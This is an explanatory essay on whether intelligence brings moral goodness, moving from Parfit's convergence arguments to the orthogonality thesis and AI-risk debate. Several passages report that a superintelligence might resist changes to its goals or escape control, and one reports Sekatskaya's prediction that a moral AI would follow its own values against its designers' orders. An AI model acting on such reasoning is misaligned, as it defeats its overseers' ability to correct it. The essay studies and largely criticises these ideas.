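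Chappell reports a reply from the philosopher David Sobel, who suggests that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. The man in agony will want it to stop, and this future desire gives him a reason today. Chappell answers that the principle gives authority to something outside the agent's present outlook, which Williams would not allow. It also gives a future desire to count blades of grass the same standing as an equally strong future desire to be out of agony. A determined subjectivist will probably accept that. The agony argument depends mainly on one premise, which subjectivists reject.

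Sharon Street attacked the earlier example in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she noticed that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, because Monday's self plans to leave Tuesday's self in agony. This conflict may explain some of our sense that he is crazy. If he doesn't mind the pain on Tuesday either, it is doubtful that he suffers at all, since Parfit himself held that what is bad about pain is being in a state one dislikes.

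Street thinks, more broadly, that there could at least in principle be "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre aims who are fully informed and entirely consistent. In her view they need not be making any mistake, because what matters to a person depends on where that person's valuing starts. Parfit would say that they fail to respond to reasons that exist. It is hard to see what could settle this disagreement except intuition about the cases. But neither philosopher gives any grounds for thinking that becoming a better planner would make the Tuesday man recover, rather than just help him book his operations more efficiently.

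Even if the agony argument succeeds, a completely selfish person could accept its conclusion, which concerns only his own agony. Parfit had tried to answer such a person in *Reasons and Persons*. A rational egoist thinks it irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much greater one later. His best explanation is that pain matters because of how it feels, and it feels the same whenever it occurs. But pain also feels the same whoever has it, so this defence of prudence is equally a defence of altruism. He could instead say that only his present desires count, but Parfit aims the agony argument at that view. The egoist might do better to say that he cares about his later pains because they will be his.

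### Agreement among theories

In *On What Matters*, Parfit made two easily confused claims about convergence, one about moral theories and the other about the people who think about morality.

Parfit's claim about moral theories is that the best versions of three rival traditions agree about which acts are wrong. Kantians ask which principles people could rationally will as universal laws. Rule consequentialists ask which rules would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Contractualists who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject. Parfit's Triple Theory combines the three tests. As quoted in Baumann's *In Search of the Trinity* (2021), it holds that an act is wrong if and only if it is forbidden by a principle that is among those that would have the best results as universal laws, is among the only ones everyone could rationally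 will as universal laws, and is one that nobody could reasonably reject.

The argument for it goes like this:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. This is Parfit's revision of Kant.
2. People can rationally will whatever they have sufficient reason to will, whether or not they want it.
3. Everyone has impartial reasons to want things to go as well as possible, and nobody's other reasons decisively outweigh these.
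4. So everyone could rationally will the principles that would make things go best.
5. There are no other principles that everyone could rationally will, because some people would lack sufficient reason to accept a worse outcome.
6. The Kantian test therefore selects the same principles as rule consequentialism.
7. If these are the only principles everyone could rationally will, it is very likely that they are also the only ones nobody could reasonably reject. Scanlon's test then selects them too.

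Gibbard (2012), in *Five Girls on a Rock*, explains the reasoning with one of Parfit's examples. Five girls are stranded on one rock and a sixth on another, and a rescuer with one lifeboat can reach only one rock. Each girl could rationally will her own rescue. Parfit thinks the sixth could also rationally will that the five be saved, though reason doesn't require her to. None of the five could rationally will that she and four others die to save one. Saving the five is therefore the only choice that all six could rationally will.

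If the sixth girl's reason to go on living decisively outweighs her reason to want the five saved, there is nothing all six could rationally will, and the argument fails at step 3. Scanlon objects on different grounds. He denies that numbers count in what we owe to each other, so his own contractualism does not imply that the rescuer owes the five their rescue.

Critics have also objected to how Parfit chose his three theories. A review reprinted by The Great Ideas (2022) says, with some justice, that he picked elements of each tradition that were already related and ignored more central features that would be much harder to reconcile. *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* (Baumann 2018) reports that members of all three traditions have complained that he misrepresents their own tradition. Mark Schroeder makes the objection most exactly in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews,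 where he argues that Kantians don't necessarily believe the principle that matches rule consequentialism. Parfit judges that principle more defensible than their own by standards they don't accept, and he derives the match from assumptions they reject. Kantians and rule consequentialists could therefore still disagree deeply, despite the match.

Gibbard is more generous. He thinks the argument succeeds "beautifully", and notes that none of the commentators in the book claims to have a truly Kantian alternative. But he concedes that he is an easy audience, because he has argued for something similar.

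If the argument works, the theories agree about which acts are wrong but still disagree about why. A consequentialist thinks breaking a promise is wrong because of what would happen if people accepted a rule permitting it, while a Kantian thinks it is wrong because not everyone could rationally will such a rule. Crisp (2020) argues in *Are we climbing the same mountain?* that agreement about the explanation is conceptually impossible, since the theories consist of rival explanations. Crisp also thinks the main contest in ethics is between consequentialists, egoists and those who believe in duties that don't depend on consequences, but Parfit's three traditions don't include egoists. This omission matters a great deal for the idea that intelligence brings goodness, because its defenders most need to show that a clever egoist would give up egoism.

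### Agreement among thinkers

The second claim is a prediction about people, which Parfit calls the Convergence Claim and defends in chapter 34 of the second volume. As Janaway (2016), in *Attitudes to suffering*, quotes it, we would have similar normative beliefs if everyone met these conditions:

- they knew all the relevant facts, apart from normative ones;
- they used the same normative concepts;
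- they understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully;
- no distorting influence affected them.

Elsewhere, Parfit says "nearly all" of us would agree. He also did not expect agreement on everything. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says that some normative questions have no answer and comparisons between very different kinds of value are often imprecise.

The prediction mattered to Parfit because he believed that we know basic normative truths by intuition. If people disagreed even under these conditions, anyone who still trusted their own intuitions would have to explain why they could see the truth when equally careful people could not. "How could we be so special?" Parfit asks. And if none of us could recognise such truths, he thought, we could not rationally believe that there are any. Many philosophers think that disagreement with an equally well-placed person should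 make us less confident in a belief. Parfit was unusually strict in thinking that we cannot rationally keep it at all unless we have reason to think we are more likely to be right.

Parfit's test case is the belief that suffering is bad in itself for the person who suffers. People who think criminals deserve to suffer share this belief, because suffering would not punish anyone if it weren't bad for them. Friedrich Nietzsche seems to reject it. He wrote that the discipline of suffering had produced every enhancement of humanity so far, and he mocked the wish to abolish suffering. Parfit replies that this was not Nietzsche's real view. He says that Nietzsche had suffered terribly and was trying to believe that everything is good, that he contradicted himself, and that some of the late passages are not sane. Janaway finds most of this unconvincing, arguing that Nietzsche was sane enough when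 he wrote *Beyond Good and Evil* and had a considered position, that suffering does not have the same value in every context. On this view, we have reason to want suffering that we can give meaning to through growth, and reason not to want suffering that remains senseless.

Parfit treats other philosophers similarly. Schroeder complains that *On What Matters* portrays Williams as lacking the concept of a reason, and several other opponents as lacking normative concepts. These people then fail the condition about shared concepts, so their dissent no longer counts against the prediction. The condition about distorting influences has the same weakness. If the only sign that a person's thinking was distorted is that he reached the wrong conclusion, no counterexample could refute the Convergence Claim, so it predicts nothing.

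Street's eccentrics raise a further problem, since they could apparently meet all four conditions and still disagree. Parfit answered that the mere possibility of such a disagreement would challenge our beliefs much less than a deep actual one. *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) quotes this answer and asks what new evidence a view gains when real people hold it. The answer helps Parfit if the question is whether human beings should trust their moral beliefs, but it helps much less with the idea that intelligence as such leads to goodness, because that idea is about every possible intelligent mind.

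A realist could also give up the prediction that moral thinkers would converge. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, thinks that Parfit concedes too much to the sceptic and that people with the right kind of psychology can have moral knowledge. This view protects moral realism but weakens the link between intelligence and moral belief, because a brilliant thinker with the wrong psychology could reason forever without finding the truth.

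Parfit's favourite comparison was with mathematics, where we also seem to learn truths by thought alone and people do come to agree. Gibbard sees an important difference in how evolution would have shaped the two abilities. Carpenters who get geometry wrong spoil their work, so it is fairly clear why natural selection would have favoured brains that get it right. There is no comparable account in which our ancestors had more children because their ethical beliefs fitted the normative facts. Cooperative ancestors may have had more children, but being cooperative is not the same as having ethical beliefs that fit those facts. Parfit says that our cognitive abilities later ceased to be governed by evolution, which may be true but doesn't explain how they came to track reasons.

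### Beliefs and motives

The Convergence Claim is about beliefs, so even if it is true, everyone could come to agree about what they have reason to do without anyone being moved to do it. Parfit's own distinction between normative and motivating reasons allows this. In *On What Matters* he uses the example of a donation that would prevent starvation. As Gibbard explains, Parfit thinks the psychological fact that thinking vividly about starvation would move someone to donate is different from the fact that there is a reason to donate. Someone could have a reason to donate even if no amount of thinking would move them to do it.

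Parfit would call such a person less than fully rational. As Chappell describes his view, failing to care about what really matters is a mistake, open to the same sort of criticism as ignoring evidence. People with perfect substantive rationality would therefore care, more or less by definition, but Parfit gives no argument that instrumental intelligence would make anyone care. The Triple Theory doesn't add one, because the sixth girl may still scream for the boat whatever the theory implies she could rationally will.

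In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith made a stronger claim, which Parfit's critics sometimes attribute to Parfit. He argued that we can have some confidence that fully rational creatures would converge in their desires. If he were right, reasoning would bring motivation with it. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) argues that Smith does not adequately justify expecting this convergence. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, thirty years after the book, Smith says that part of his argument was wrong, namely its account of what makes desires for ends open to rational criticism, though he thinks a better account is available.

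### Would convergence be widespread, accurate and motivating?

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider moral belief and motive together in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity's long-term future will go well. They imagine a world where people can consult artificial advisers far more intelligent than any philosopher, and ask whether most people with power would then reach the correct moral view and be significantly motivated to pursue the good. By this motive they mean a wish to do whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something unexpected. Someone who would keep helping the poor after learning that something else was better does not have it.

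They give little weight to existing moral agreement. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want can both vote for hospitals, because health helps with both. They will disagree once technology can give each of them exactly the life they think best. In the same way, two people who start walking from the same spot are close together after 10 metres, whatever their directions, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

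Agreement can also have causes unrelated to truth. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that if such explanations are plausible, moral convergence does not by itself support realism. One of the Forethought essay's examples is the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, when its president said he had received a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

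Their main argument is a dilemma. If moral realism is true, people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the correct view will probably strike most of them as strange and may demand things they don't want to do. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate, people may prefer not to learn the truth, as some of us avoid lectures about how much we should give to charity. If such beliefs don't necessarily motivate, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.

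If realism is false, what each person morally ought to do will be closer to what that person already wants, but there is little reason to expect different people to reach the same moral views. Ethics has many "free parameters", choices that logic and evidence don't settle. Even two classical utilitarians, who agree that only the sum of happiness matters, still have to decide which of a vast range of possible experiences are best. They also have to choose how to reflect, for example how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition, and different starting points will lead to different choices.

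The realist half of the dilemma depends on the correct view being alien to most people, which Parfit would probably have disputed. His central example, that agony gives us reason to avoid it, is about as familiar as a moral claim can be. It is harder to say the same of the demand for impartiality. The Forethought essay describes someone who buys his partner a birthday present even though he suspects that, after years of reflection, he could no longer justify spending the money.

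The other half is a strong argument against exact agreement, which Moorhouse and MacAskill need because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the value available. It is a weaker argument against rough agreement, since people who never settle which pleasures are best might still all come to oppose torture, and for many purposes that would be enough. But this rough agreement would come from starting points that humans happen to share, so it gives no assurance that a mind with different starting points would agree.

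## From reason as a tool to the orthogonality thesis

Hume's critics thought he had left out half of what reason does, but in the twentieth century many philosophers and social scientists defined reason as he had. Bertrand Russell wrote in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954) that reason is choosing the right means to an end, and has nothing to do with choosing the end. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found artificial intelligence, described reason in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983) as a gun for hire that can be used for good goals or bad ones.

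A definition can't settle whether some ends are more worth having than others. Parfit could have accepted Russell's usage and asked for another word for the ability to recognise such ends. But Russell's definition suited people who wanted to predict or build decision-makers, because they could study choice without first agreeing about ethics.

### Two landlords with the same beliefs

Expected-utility theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern put on a formal footing in the 1940s, makes the separation exact. An agent's probabilities represent what she believes will follow from each act. Her utilities represent how much she wants each outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results:

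EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

A rational agent chooses the act with the highest total. Her preferences must be consistent, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The theory puts no other limit on what she wants.

Suppose two landlords each have a sick tenant. Both believe that eviction has a 0.8 chance of bringing in an extra £10,000 and a 0.6 chance of making the tenant's illness worse. If she stays, the landlord gets no extra money, and she has a 0.1 chance of getting worse anyway. Both landlords value £1,000 at 1 unit. The first does not care about the tenant's health, while the second counts a worse illness as −20 units.

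| | Evict | Let her stay |
|---|---|---|
| First landlord | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0 |
| Second landlord | (0.8 × 10) − (0.6 × 20) = −4 | −(0.1 × 20) = −2 |

The first landlord evicts and the second doesn't, though they agree on every fact and do the same arithmetic. If a doctor then convinces them both that eviction has a 0.9 probability of making the tenant's health worse, the second landlord's figure for eviction drops to −10 and the first's stays at 8. If the doctor says 0.3 instead, the second landlord's figure rises to 2, and she evicts too. News about the tenant's health can change the second landlord's decision but not the first's.

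None of this shows that the first landlord is free of error. The theory has no place for a mistaken utility, so anyone who believes utilities can be mistaken will say it is incomplete. But the theory does show how to build an agent like him. Stuart Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) that if engineers write a machine's utilities into its program, they can replace them without changing how it plans. He adds that neural networks and human beings have no such separate part to replace, so for them the independence of intelligence and goals needs another argument.

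### Early hopes for a moral superintelligence

The question became more pressing when people began to write about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) accepted that such a machine could easily surpass us in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking. But he held that its designers would choose its original motives. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and could resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a machine might excel at moral philosophy but use it only to make more paperclips, perhaps by persuading people to give up materials it needs.

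Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known people warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, once believed that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls being asked in the 1990s how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral. He thought it obvious, since he had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation and betrayal, to a chimpanzee. The chimpanzee example is evidence that morality requires some intelligence, but not that more intelligence is enough to produce it.

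By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he describes and rejects in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, every outcome has the same worth, so that possibility can't affect what we should do. We should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Finding that meaning seems too hard for humans, so we should build a superintelligence to do it. If the superintelligence then wiped us out, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right, and no one could object in either case.

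The argument leaves out the possibility that something is right but the machine never discovers it or doesn't care. Yudkowsky says he was thinking of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion, so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. In *Could Anything Be Right?* he identifies a separate gap, about what the machine would come to believe. He had assumed that a superintelligence would reason its way to the right answer, without asking where it would get a procedure for discovering morality if nobody had supplied one.

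In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI, he realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, so the institute turned most of its research to that.

His old wager still has defenders. The forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the odds of moral realism at about 85%, and suggests that if moral realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. But people who reject moral realism usually still care whether they die.

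The philosopher David Chalmers took the hopeful view more seriously. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones. He observed that if Kant was right that a fully rational being would be fully moral, and if intelligence goes with rationality, we could expect a "morality explosion" as well. The resulting machines would presumably be benign, but they would also be harder to control, since they might reject as irrational the values we had given them.

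Chalmers had several doubts about whether greater intelligence would make a machine more moral. A more intelligent machine may not be more rational. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, and a more intelligent machine need not have that sort. Even if intelligence affects values, it might not make them more moral. Kant may also be wrong. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain, and he noted that discussions of AI tend to assume a mind in which goals are separate from reasoning. Such minds are possible, at least in limited systems. He thought it less obvious that all AIs would have minds of this kind, or that humans do.

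### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the Humean position its current name in debates about AI, the orthogonality thesis. It holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal, so the two are like axes at right angles on a graph. He allowed some exceptions, since a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

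By "intelligence" he meant instrumental intelligence, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. This is why the thesis doesn't stand or fall with Hume's theory of motivation. Suppose that Hume was wrong and that some beliefs move people to act without any help from desire. Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could still be true:

- The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever motive the belief supplied.
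- It might become as intelligent as we like without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind.
- Engineers might be able to build a system so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, and still make it pursue any goal they chose.

Bostrom deals with Parfit in a similar way. The man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he can still be an excellent planner, which is all Bostrom means by "intelligent". Even if there are objective moral facts that necessarily motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty that understanding requires.

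These replies depend largely on how intelligence is defined. If critics insist that a being blind to moral reasons isn't truly intelligent, Bostrom can talk about planning skill instead, because he mainly wants to know what powerful systems would do. But no definition can guarantee that planning skill can grow without limit in a being that remains blind to moral reasons. A machine that predicts people well may have to understand their morality, but it could do so without sharing it, just as a con artist has to understand what his victim considers fair.

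### What can exist and what is likely

Armstrong defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, but he writes that the "Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false" because some goals are exceptions. Some of these refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient, and it is hard to see how it became efficient in the first place. Other goals are too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

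Armstrong's argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations, but we can imagine giving an agent like it some strange goal and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal well. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible has to say that even this agent would fail to design one, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong incentive would fail too. They also have to say that such a society couldn't successfully pursue the goal itself. Armstrong finds this last claim especially hard to square with what we know of people, who have eagerly pursued all sorts of goals.

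Armstrong sets out to prove that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the goals of machines that people could build. He says his arguments also make a stronger claim more likely, that people could build a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal, but he doesn't think he has proved it. He concludes that designers can't count on intelligence to supply good goals, so they will have to work carefully to instil them.

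These claims are about what is possible, so they don't rule out a correlation between intelligence and goodness. A tall person can weigh less than a short one, but tall people are heavier on average. Intelligent machines could likewise be mostly kind because of how people build them, and the orthogonality thesis would still be true. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of going from saying that a hostile superintelligence is possible to saying that it is likely. The complaint is fair when someone does this, since estimating the likelihood takes evidence about how developers train their systems.

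### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon don't attack the thesis directly. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, attack an argument that uses it. The argument is that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and that AI therefore threatens human existence. They say that the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If both premises use the same sense of the word, Müller and Cannon think at least one of them is false. (They accept that purely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.)

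In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström explains Müller and Cannon's reasoning and replies to it. He describes their example of a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. If the machine can work out that it can't win once someone switches it off, they ask, why can't it also work out that killing everyone would be bad, and reconsider its goal?

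Häggström answers that the machine can think about anything we can, including its own goals, but it needs some standard to judge them by. If a paperclip maximiser considers whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems, its only standard is the number of paperclips, and changing its goal would usually mean fewer of them. He allows for exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in its path unless the maximiser changed its goal, and offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Since all of this reasoning serves a goal, Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

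His reply is weaker where he says that "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for the Go player, because there "negative utility" means winning fewer games. A superintelligence should be able to understand what other people mean by their words. He does better when he gives the sentence a fixed meaning, for example that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, because the Go player can agree that this is true and still care only about Go.

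He also admits to some circularity. When a colleague suggested that the maximiser might recognise a worthier goal and adopt it, he answered that paperclips had then never been its final goal. This answer assumes that a very intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

Häggström thinks the machine would reform itself only if three things were true: there is an objective morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that learns it is compelled to act on it. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The last condition is much stronger than ordinary motivational internalism, which holds only that moral judgments give us some motive to act, not necessarily one that outweighs our other motives. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out. Even if they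 do, we might not like the result. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a superintelligence might rearrange the matter in our bodies into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström imagines an agent's goals changing over time until they settle. They could settle on almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas all agents would end up with the same ones if the Tall Order is right. An intermediate possibility is that there are a moderate number of final outcomes, in which case the designer's choice of initial goals would matter a great deal.

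### Two challenges from 2026

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful about objective morality. In *Against Coercion*, she compares it to mathematics, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all accept the same correct proof. If moral truths are like that, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and AI will agree about them. She isn't certain, because nobody knows how either would discover them.

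She also says that recognising an obligation does not compel an agent to fulfil it, since a free agent can knowingly do wrong. Yet she predicts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values it finds, even against its designers' orders. These claims are consistent only if being a genuine moral agent includes a settled willingness to do what is right. A brilliant planner might lack that willingness, so her argument supports the link from intelligence to moral belief much better than the link from belief to action.

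Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that intelligence can't work without values because of the frame problem, the difficulty of telling which of countless facts and possible consequences matter without checking them all. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) says that a machine devoted only to making paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, from termites to meteorites, and would never finish. Animals avoid this problem because evolution has given them many overlapping preferences that rule out most options in advance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid it by learning from human writing, which mixes knowledge with values. If someone asks such a model to design a paperclip factory, he thinks there is no chance that it will propose human flesh as a raw material.

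Heylighen may well be right that an intelligent system needs some way of ignoring what is irrelevant. But he defines values as systematic preferences, which need not be moral. An experienced burglar ignores most of what he sees in a house, and his sense of what matters makes him better at burglary. Human writing also includes many villains whose plans make sense. Heylighen's argument counts against a machine that has one goal and no habits of attention, but the orthogonality thesis is broader than that.

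In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett accept growing evidence that more capable deployed systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive work by developers, who use human ratings to reward acceptable answers and test the systems for dangerous ones. A highly capable model that never had this training, or has been retrained to remove its effects, doesn't show the same agreement. The correlation could therefore disappear if competition led companies to spend less on safety.

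### Why people expect clever machines to be kind

Myers and Everett mainly wanted to know whether ordinary people infer goodness from intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in all, and registered their plans for each study in advance. In Study 2b, 362 people in the UK read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Each agent started with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent, Tom through a breakthrough pill and OmegaAI through a breakthrough in machine learning. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards.

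Before and after the breakthrough, participants rated the agent's moral competence, such as how well it understood moral norms, and its moral motivation, meaning how much it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent agent to understand morality better, but participants also expected it to care more. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. When the researchers asked another 365 people directly, in Study 3, they too said the increase in intelligence would strengthen the agent's moral motivation, by about as much for Tom as for OmegaAI. They expected the increase to make both agents more trustworthy and also more dangerous.

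These results show how strong the intuition is, even among people who have just read a definition of intelligence that doesn't support it, but they are not evidence that the intuition is true. Part of the increase may reflect a belief that the more intelligent agent has motives at all, since an agent that can hardly achieve anything may not seem capable of caring about fairness. People who have used polite, well-trained chatbots also have some reason to associate capable AI with good manners, though Myers and Everett warn that anyone who credits the intelligence instead of the training will be wrong about a capable model that never had that training.
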